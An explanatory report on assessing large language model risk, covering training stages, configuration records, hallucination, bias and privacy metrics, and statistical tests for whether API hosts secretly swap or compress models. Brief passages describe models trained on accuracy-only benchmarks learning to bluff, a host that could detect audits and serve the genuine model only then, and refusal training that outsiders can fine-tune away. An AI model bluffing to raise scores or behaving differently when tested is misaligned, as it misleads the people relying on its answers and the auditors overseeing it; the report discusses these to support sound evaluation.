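# How training and deployment change the risks of large language models, and how to classify models by risk

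## How a language model is built, deployed and judged for risk

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network, which developers set by training it on large collections of text. Companies and public bodies now use such models in search, programming, customer service, law and medicine. In most of these uses, a model may state falsehoods as fact, treat some people unfairly, or expose private information. How serious each risk is depends on the model's training and on the setting in which people use it.

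Suppose a company uses a model in a public chatbot, where anyone can ask about anything, and a hospital uses the same model in an assistant that reads patient records. Such hospital assistants exist. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare on its GPT-5.2 models, which it also offered to outside developers (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later link to Epic, an electronic health record system, that lets clinicians ask what has changed since a patient's last visit. Stanford Health Care built its own assistant, ChatEHR, which Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) likens to ChatGPT with access to each patient's record.

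If the chatbot gets the date of a medieval battle wrong, it does little harm, but a wrong dose in a medication summary could injure someone. The chatbot has no patient files to leak, although it may repeat personal details from its training text. The hospital assistant can reach thousands of files, and one mistake in its access rules could show a file to the wrong employee. Unlike a public chatbot's operator, however, the hospital can limit use to trained staff, and a clinician can check an answer against the record before acting on it. Whether a model is safe therefore depends on which risk is being assessed, how the model is deployed, and how much of that risk the people affected can bear.

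### The stages of development

In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful or private material, and train the network to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, states that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may well continue a question with more questions.

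Post-training turns the base model into something that answers requests. The original developer usually combines several methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model is trained to favour the kind rated higher. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that meet a goal, and for mathematics or code a program can often check whether an answer earns the reward. Post-training largely shapes a model's manner, including when it refuses a request.

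After release, other people often train the model further. A hospital group might fine-tune it on radiology reports so that it learns their vocabulary and format. The *International AI Safety Report* groups this fine-tuning with the developer's own post-training, but it is better to assess them separately. Fine-tuning usually involves a different party and different data, and it happens after the original developer has finished testing.

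Distillation and compression make models cheaper to run. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student needs only those outputs, so a developer can distil from a model whose weights are secret. Compression changes the weights themselves. Quantisation stores them at lower numerical precision, and pruning deletes some of them. The smaller model may keep the larger one's name.

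Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model new information without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, along with the question. The hospital assistant depends on RAG because this morning's laboratory result cannot have been in its training text.

Developers commonly add image or audio input by attaching an encoder, a second network that converts a picture or recording into numbers the language model can process alongside text. They then train the parts to work together. This lets the assistant take in a scanned referral letter or a recorded consultation, including any personal details in it.

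Safeguards are the controls that a deployer applies around the model. They include a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, access rules and human review. In practice, developers go back and forth between the stages, and many keep changing a product long after its release.

### Model and system

The *International AI Safety Report* uses GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the weights) plus the architecture needed to run them. It defines a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under the paper's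 rule, an element belongs to the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The rule gives the following result for the hospital assistant.

| Element | In the hospital assistant | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained network | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra weights trained on radiology reports | Model |
| System prompt | An instruction to report only what the record contains | System |
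| Retrieval database | The patient records | System |
| Temperature | A setting for how much chance enters the choice of each token | System |
| Filter | A list of blocked words, or a trained classifier | System; a trained classifier has parameters and may itself count as a model |
| User's question | "Which results are new?" | Neither; it is passing input |

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, treating a bare model as a system with nothing added. This makes little difference to an assessor, because they also want testing to cover prompts and retrieval databases. In their example, a model has no skill at cyberattacks, but the system may gain some if a deployer pastes the manual for an attack tool into the system prompt.

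This distinction has already mattered in law. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app over obscene output. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components the developers had added drew out the behaviour. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, by contrast, concerned the model itself. The data protection authority objected to the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. Service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures, but these could not remove any personal data already stored in the weights.

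Developers' labels don't reliably show whether a document covers only a model or also the system around it. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers filters in the product. A safer unit for judging risk is the configuration, meaning one exact combination of model version, settings and system components, because a test result strictly describes only the configuration that the tester ran.

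### Hallucination, bias and privacy exposure

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. It may contradict or go beyond a source given to the model, such as a patient's record, or it may contradict facts about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls the first kind a faithfulness hallucination and the second a factuality hallucination. An answer can be one kind without being the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input text says Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 is factually correct but unfaithful to the text. The reverse is more worrying in a hospital. If a record wrongly omits an allergy, an assistant that reports "no known allergies" is faithful to the record but wrong about the patient.

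Researchers have not settled on one scheme for defining hallucination, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice determines what a test measures. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of standard tests, compares answers with the input or the training data and treats truth about the world separately. Under that scheme, an answer that was correct at training time but is now out of date does not count as a hallucination. This is a sensible way to study how models fail, but outdated dosing advice can still harm a patient, so an assessor concerned with harm should count the outdated answer as false.

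One kind of bias is stereotyped content, as when a chatbot asked for stories about hospitals makes every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man. Fact-checking will not catch all of it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) explains that a stereotype can do harm even when the trait is accurate, because repeating it constantly reinforces a group's standing in society.

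The other is unequal treatment of people. An assistant might recommend urgent follow-up for one patient and not for another whose record differs only in the surname. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term allocational bias for an unequal distribution of money, opportunities or services. It lists quality of service as a further dimension, which would cover an assistant that summarises English notes well and Spanish notes badly. The paper also describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of stereotyped representation. That may be right about causes, but testers still need to check for stereotyped text and unequal treatment separately, because a system can rank two patients differently without producing a stereotyped sentence.

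Privacy exposure covers the ways a system can leak or infer personal information. A model's weights may hold passages of training text that it can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. Information can also leak from retrieved documents, user inputs and stored logs, and a model may infer an illness or a religion that nobody stated. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that a privacy test must specify where the data sit, because each location needs its own protection. For example, measures against memorisation do not stop a search tool from fetching records a user has no right to see.

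### The risk profile

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, write a model's risks as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers:

R(M) = [r1, r2, ..., rn]

Each entry measures vulnerability on one dimension, and a higher number means more risk. For a deployed product, M has to stand for the whole configuration. In the hospital, r1 might be the share of summaries that contain an unsupported statement, r2 the difference in urgent referral rates between two groups of patients, and r3 the share of users' attempts to obtain another patient's data that succeed.

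Averaging the entries in a profile can be badly misleading. For example, two invented profiles, [0.05, 0.05, 0.50] and [0.20, 0.20, 0.20], both average 0.20, but the first configuration leaks another patient's data in half of all attempts. No hospital could accept that, however accurate the summaries were. In an average, high accuracy offsets frequent leaks, even though the patients whose data leak may gain nothing from the accuracy.

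A second problem is that an average of the scores depends on their units. Meng and colleagues warn against comparing scores across dimensions, because the dimensions measure different kinds of behaviour. Suppose configuration A has a hallucination score of 0.10 and leaks 4 records per thousand queries, while B scores 0.40 and leaks 3. The averages are 2.05 and 1.70, so B looks safer. If we count leaks per hundred queries instead, the averages become 0.25 and 0.35, so A looks safer.

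Weighting the entries by importance would help only if everyone agreed on the weights, and a hospital and a public chatbot operator have good reason to disagree. Keeping the list intact lets each of them set its own limit for each risk.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

Even a single entry in the profile may not show why a system fails. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the properties of AI systems to the fragility of a wine glass, which describes what would happen if someone struck it. The paper distinguishes a capability, which is what a model can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A capability shows in how success changes as tasks become harder, and a propensity in how behaviour changes with incentives, for example when a user presses for an answer.

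In their notation, a tester estimates p(v | π, θ), the probability of behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. To measure a capability, the tester varies the difficulty in π and holds the system fixed. To measure a propensity, the tester varies whatever encourages or discourages the behaviour.

A system can be strong on the first count and poor on the second. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of software that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group as it does so. More skill at scheduling would not cure it. They also note that more capability helps with a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. A model that answers every question will state falsehoods when it lacks the facts, and one that abstains (declines to answer because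 the answer is not known) at the slightest doubt is of little use. Their formula for success has two limits:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits the task allows, and a sets how sharply success falls off at those limits. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely between the limits and unlikely far outside them. If b_u grows without bound, so that the tendency can never be too strong, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for a capability.

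Sharkey and colleagues define a system's affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. For example, a model that can browse the web needs an internet connection to do so, and a model that fails at adding six-digit numbers may succeed with access to an online calculator. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, uses the same division. It lists hallucination and discriminatory bias among propensities, and access to tools and the level of human oversight among affordances and related sources of risk.

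Privacy exposure involves all three. The hospital assistant discloses a record to the wrong person only if it can reproduce the contents, tends to comply with the request, and has access to the record. Training can weaken the tendency to comply, and the hospital controls the access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends removing affordances the task doesn't need and narrowing the permissions on the rest. It was written about more extreme dangers, but the recommendation also suits this case.

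Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the model's affordances. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore applies two standards. An assessor can judge a hosted product as its provider intends to run it, with system prompt, refusal training and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, the assessor has to estimate the most a well-resourced outsider could get from the model by fine-tuning it. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests has little effect on that estimate, because the outsider can train it away.

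## Identifying the model and recording its history

Before measuring any risk, an assessor has to establish which configuration is running, and the product name is rarely enough to identify it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that run on the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra filters, and released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners with some of those filters lifted. When a filter on Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A hospital that tested Fable 5 on discharge summaries and then used it for questions about viruses could be relying on a model it had never tested.

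### The configuration record

The assessor should keep one dated record for each configuration and open a new one whenever an entry changes.

| Field | What to record | Who usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Exact identifier, with a snapshot date or file hash if there is one | Developer |
| Training data | Types of source, languages, latest collection date, any use of personal or user data | Developer |
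| Post-training | Methods used and behaviour the developer aimed for | Developer |
| Later fine-tunes and merges | Each step in order: who did it, when, from which model, with what data | Whoever made the change |
| Teacher models | Every model whose outputs served as training data | Developer or modifier |
| Numerical precision | Format of the weights in use, such as 16-bit or 4-bit | Host |
| Host | Company running the model, address of the service, any reseller in between | Deployer |
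| Settings | Temperature, length limit, repetition penalties, reasoning effort | Deployer and host |
| System prompt | Full text, including anything the host adds | Deployer and host |
| Retrieval sources | Each collection, its last update and its access rules | Deployer |
| Tools | Each tool and its permissions | Deployer |
| Filters | What each one blocks, and whether a refusal or another model follows | Developer, host and deployer |
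| Data retention | Who keeps prompts and answers, for how long, and whether anyone trains on them | Developer, host and deployer |

Modifications to a model include merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. The order of modifications matters, because fine-tuning a model and then compressing it produces a different network than compressing it and then fine-tuning it.

The entries about the surrounding system can matter as much as the model's history. Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. A hospital that uses the same weights with its own system prompt may not get the correction. Settings matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for programmers, lists five levels of reasoning effort for that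 model. A test at the highest level is weak evidence about a product that runs at the lowest.

A provider's data retention policy can determine whether a hospital may use a model. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A hospital's data could include patients' names and diagnoses.

### What developers publish

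The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act provides a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. The form is meant for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems. Signatories to the code commit to keeping the documentation up to date, according to the summary at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

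Developers should give downstream providers the model's name, release date and size range, the broad categories of its training data, a general description of how they cleaned the data, and the name of any earlier general-purpose model that they modified or fine-tuned. Only regulators can request a description of the training stages, the methods for obtaining data, and the measures against bias and unlawful use of personal data. Evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, also goes only to regulators. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A hospital would need the hash to confirm that it had downloaded the right weights. The form has no field for numerical precision.

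The form's parentage field also leaves out teachers. Developers can answer just as narrowly in the separate public summary that the Act requires. Under "model dependencies", OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Several pages later, it lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic training data, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. An assessor who read only the first answer would leave the teacher field empty.

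The rest of the summary is broad. OpenAI puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range available, and names one large public dataset, Common Crawl. OpenAI also confirms that it may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings. Because the summary also applies to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, it cannot show how the training data differ between releases.

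System cards contain more about a model's behaviour than about its origins. Anthropic's card describes post-training in one sentence and attributes some training data to "other models" without naming them there. Developers also revise these documents, so the record should include the date of each one the assessor used. For example, OpenAI added clarifications about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication.

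*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of disclosure, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, although the comparison is rough because 55 of the indicators were new. Seven developers disclosed which models theirs derived from, while Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not. All 13 published a change log, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek, had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without such a protocol, a customer may struggle to tell which version a logged change affected.

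OpenAI's later statement about GPT-6 Astra suggests that the EU rules are prompting disclosure of some of the missing information, but their reach is uneven. The European Commission's list of signatories, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models others can download and modify. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also warns that developers increasingly share information privately. That may help a regulator or a large customer, but a small clinic will see little of it.

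### How a name and a model come apart

Even a complete record can go out of date without any visible sign. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists the default snapshot (the fixed version that a request reaches) under the same undated name as the model. A customer who logs only that name could not tell from the log whether the snapshot had been replaced.

A developer can also change a safeguard without changing the model's name. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the first version of Anthropic's card, which described a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. Users would not see the safeguard operate, and it would not pass their requests to another model. Two days after releasing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model. Anyone who had tested those requests on the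 first day would have had to test them again.

Hosts can also change how a model behaves. Many companies run open-weight models and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests. To save money, a host may compress the weights or send some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) classified 36 endpoints, the separate addresses at which hosts offer a model, for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two open-weight models on the marketplace OpenRouter. Ten served roughly 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature that the customer requested. Such choices need not be dishonest. Even the official service from Qwen's developer behaved differently from the bare weights at their default settings, because it applied a penalty that discourages repeated words.

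In public repositories, the person who uploads a modified model normally states which model it was made from, known as its parent. On Hugging Face, a large repository, an uploader can leave out the parent or name the wrong one, and anyone who builds on that model inherits the error. A modified model may retain personal data that its parent memorised, so an assessor who doesn't know the parent cannot look up what to test for.

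If the weights are available, the assessor can compare them with those of the supposed parent, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights nearly unchanged. Outputs are weaker evidence. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured distances between the outputs of 13 models and found that models usually resembled others in their family more than others of their size, but some generations of GPT models were far apart. A large distance therefore does not disprove a claimed family connection. Distances also do not show which of two similar models came first.

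### Testing whether two services run the same model

Language models choose tokens partly by chance, so two different answers to one prompt prove nothing. A tester has to compare many answers. Gao and colleagues collect samples from a trusted reference and from the service under test, then estimate the distance between them:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are reference answers to a prompt, b and b′ are the service's answers to the same prompt, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. Suppose reference answers match one another at 10 positions on average, the service's answers match one another at 14, and mixed pairs match at 9. Then D = 10 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be near zero. To find out how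 large D gets by chance, the tester can shuffle answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It also detected more than half of fine-tuned versions after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the models were fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

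Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models at nine hosts in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost at most a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no host saw the results before publication.

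Those results are now out of date for the hosts, but the method remains useful. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. At one, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. In the Llama study, output distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how far endpoints differed in coding accuracy, so an endpoint that fails needs new risk tests before anyone can call it more dangerous.

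A host that recognises a test could answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid conspicuous queries. The tester sends ordinary prompts, generates many answers to each on a local copy of the genuine model, and finds where the service's answer ranks among them on a numerical score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

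Both methods struggle when a host swaps only a small share of the answers. The test by Mei and colleagues addresses this case by calculating how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is the surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it), H is the expected surprise at that point, and σ² is the variance. The tester first finds the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero, which corrects for much of the effect of an honest host's settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit derived from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

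For each of the 26 ordinary endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least 69% power to detect a host that replaced a tenth of its answers, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 US cents in API charges. The two older methods had no power on the short-answer version of this task, although Mei and colleagues had adapted both themselves. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When Mei and colleagues took that release's long answers from the developer's own platform, power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

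An assessor should therefore choose a test based on what they want to find out. The method of Mei and colleagues treats some compression as legitimate, and every Qwen endpoint with 4-bit weights passed it. The test by Gao and colleagues, with full-precision weights as the reference, is better for finding out whether a host compresses a model. A closed model's weights are not available for comparison, but the assessor can save a few hundred answers on the day of the risk tests and use them as the reference later. This can reveal a change since that day, but not what the developer was running then.

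### When a field is unknown

The entry "N/A" in the Model Documentation Form can mislead because it has two meanings. Under parentage it means that the model has no parent, but under energy use it means that the developer could not make an estimate. The energy section sensibly adds that a developer who cannot give the figure should state what kind of information is missing. A configuration record should likewise distinguish "none", "unknown" and "withheld", and note whom the assessor asked and when.

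The next step is to replace the missing fact with a measurement where one is available. If a host will not disclose the numerical precision at which it runs the model, the assessor can run the risk tests on that host's endpoint instead of relying on the developer's results. A model whose parent model is unknown needs the full set of tests, because nobody can tell which earlier results might apply to it.

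Questioning a model cannot establish some facts, such as how long its host keeps the logs. When such a fact is unknown, the assessor should assume the worst realistic answer and ask whether the deployment could tolerate it. A public chatbot about medieval history probably could. A hospital should not send patient records to a host until it has the retention period in writing.

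## Measuring hallucination, bias and privacy leakage

After identifying which configuration is running, the assessor measures its risks in a way that allows comparison with other configurations. Two tests can produce the same percentage for very different behaviour, often because the percentages are based on different totals. The assessor should therefore keep the raw counts from every test and state what each percentage is a share of.

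### Which answers to count

Suppose three invented models each take a test of 1,000 factual questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 360 | 40 | 180 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 360 | 20 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly (hallucination rate) | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 37.5% | 6.3% | 18.4% |
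| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 36% | 4% | 18% |

Models A and C both have a hallucination rate of 90%, but C gives half as many false answers. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, and C lacks the right answer half as often as A. The bottom row is more useful to a hospital choosing between the two, because it shows how many false answers its staff would encounter. The hallucination rate is more informative for comparing A and B, which have the right answer equally often and differ only in how often they abstain when they lack it.

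A discharge summary contains many statements, so the tester also has to choose whether to count errors by statement or by summary. If 100 summaries contain 20 statements each, and 30 unsupported statements appear in 25 of the summaries, the error rate is 1.5% of statements or 25% of summaries. The rate per summary is more useful to a clinician, since one invented drug allergy can make an otherwise accurate summary unreliable.

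The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs MLCR-AA, a set of 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes if at least two of three automated judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. This standard is demanding, but an answer might still pass with claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts, so a hospital would need to check for those separately.

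### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a useful current comparison of factual recall without documents or search tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and unattempted answers. It also gives a net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and ignores abstentions.

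Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October figures for both Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. The values marked "about" and all the false-answer counts are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | False answers per 100 questions | Net score |
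|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | about 65–79% | 12–21 | about 44–67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | about 57% | 79% | 12 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | about 65% | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 58% | 5 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 48% | 2 | 46 |

Opus 5.5's accuracy a must satisfy a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48, which gives about 65%. Astra's accuracy was the second-highest, after Fable 5.2's, so it lies between Opus's and Fable's.

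Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, but there are so few of these questions that it still has the highest net score on the test. Argon guesses far less and gives about a sixth as many wrong answers, but it fails to answer half of the questions correctly. A low rate of wrong answers on the questions a model cannot answer correctly does not show that the model has much knowledge. On the first version of the test, the lowest such rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

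Hallucination rates should be reported with the effort setting. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, a gap as large as the one between Carbon and Argon at high effort. Rates can also differ greatly between models with similar knowledge. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's accuracy was only 4 points higher.

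Developers' own figures may come from quite different tests. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several results in its GPT-6 Astra launch post after publication, including a hallucination rate originally given as 4.2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model at maximum effort on version 1.1. Both numbers could be right, but an assessor can't compare them directly.

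### A penalty for guessing

Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so models A and B above would tie, but a guess has some chance of scoring a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical lower bound on the errors of base models and examines how ten popular benchmarks treat uncertainty. Nine of them marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper argues that developers who optimise models for such tests teach them to bluff.

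Its remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Setting t = 0 removes the penalty, which makes the score ordinary accuracy.

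The choice of t can reverse a ranking. AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to t = 0.5, where Fable leads and Argon ranks behind both Carbon and Opus. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, the same answers would give Argon a score of about 30, Carbon 15, Fable −30 and Opus −90. This recalculation is slightly unfair to Fable and Opus, because a model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions for this reason. Without it, they argue, accuracy and errors trade off against each other, and no single model is best unless it is always correct.

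Stating a threshold t doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an older open-weight model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The tester therefore has to check whether the model abstains more often as t rises.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks because harm depends on the application and its users. A hospital testing its own assistant knows both, so it might set t at 0.95 for questions about doses, making the penalty for a wrong answer 19 points, and much lower for questions about visiting hours.

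### Two kinds of bias test

Stereotype questionnaires are easy to run. A typical item is a short description of a surgeon and a nurse leaving a ward, followed by the question "Which of them is a woman?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell, because the text doesn't include that information. The tester counts how often the model picks the stereotyped person, the other person or neither.

As with hallucination rates, bias scores depend on the denominator. Suppose a model replies "cannot tell" to 950 of 1,000 such questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 40 and the opposite answer to 10. Of the replies that pick someone, 80% are stereotyped. Measured against all 1,000 questions, the excess of stereotyped answers over opposite ones is (40 − 10)/1,000, or 3%. Both numbers are correct, and a report should include the three counts behind them.

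A good score on a bias questionnaire is weak evidence that a model treats people equally, because the format is easy to recognise and a model can learn to answer "cannot tell" whenever it appears.

A paired test checks for unequal treatment directly. The tester copies a realistic record, changes only the surname, and submits each version in a separate conversation. The tester needs several names per group, because any one name can also suggest an age or a social class. To test for dialect bias, the tester rewrites a patient's message in another dialect, and speakers of both dialects confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

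Suppose 1,000 pairs produce the following results:

| | Version 2: urgent | Version 2: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1: urgent** | 200 | 30 |
| **Version 1: not urgent** | 10 | 760 |

The assistant refers 23% of patients urgently under the first set of names and 21% under the second, a difference of 2 percentage points. It treats the two versions differently in 40 pairs, or 4%. The tester should report both the 2-point difference and the 4%, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the difference.

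Some of those 40 changes may be due to chance. The tester can estimate how many by submitting identical copies of each record and counting how often the decision changes. Random changes should also be equally likely in either direction. If names had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about twice in 1,000 tests, as it would with 40 coin tosses. The 2-point difference is therefore probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points.

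An assistant can pass the paired test while performing equally badly for both groups, for example by missing half of the urgent cases in each. Clinicians should therefore also decide which patients needed a referral, so that the tester can compare the share of urgent cases missed in each group.

### Three measures of privacy leakage

Privacy figures can differ by orders of magnitude because testers ask different things of a model.

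| Measure | What the tester counts | What a low figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Requests for personal details that produce the true details | The model may hold the data but decline to give them |
| Extraction rate | Known training records that the model reproduces | Other records, or more persistent attempts, may do worse |
| Membership inference | Records that a tester correctly identifies as part of the training data | The model may still reveal data in a deployment through other routes |

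A tester who asks a model directly for private information has to know the correct answer. If the model gives a telephone number, the tester can tell whether it was leaked or hallucinated only by comparing it with the real one. In a hospital, the safest approach is to place invented patients in a test copy of the record system. A leak then harms nobody, and a program can search the model's replies for the exact details that were planted.

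Testers should calculate extraction rates both per attempt and per record. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts on each of 1,000 training records, and 40 of the 20,000 attempts succeed, or 0.2%. If those successes involve 25 different records, the model has exposed 2.5% of the records. The first figure measures how often an attempt succeeds, and the second measures how many people the whole campaign has affected. A report that gives either figure should also give the number of attempts per record, since more attempts raise the second figure. Weak tests can also miss side effects of a change that stronger tests would reveal.

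Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in the training data. A record's inclusion can be sensitive even when the model reveals none of its contents. For example, if a clinic fine-tuned a model only on records of its HIV patients, proof that someone's record was included would disclose their diagnosis.

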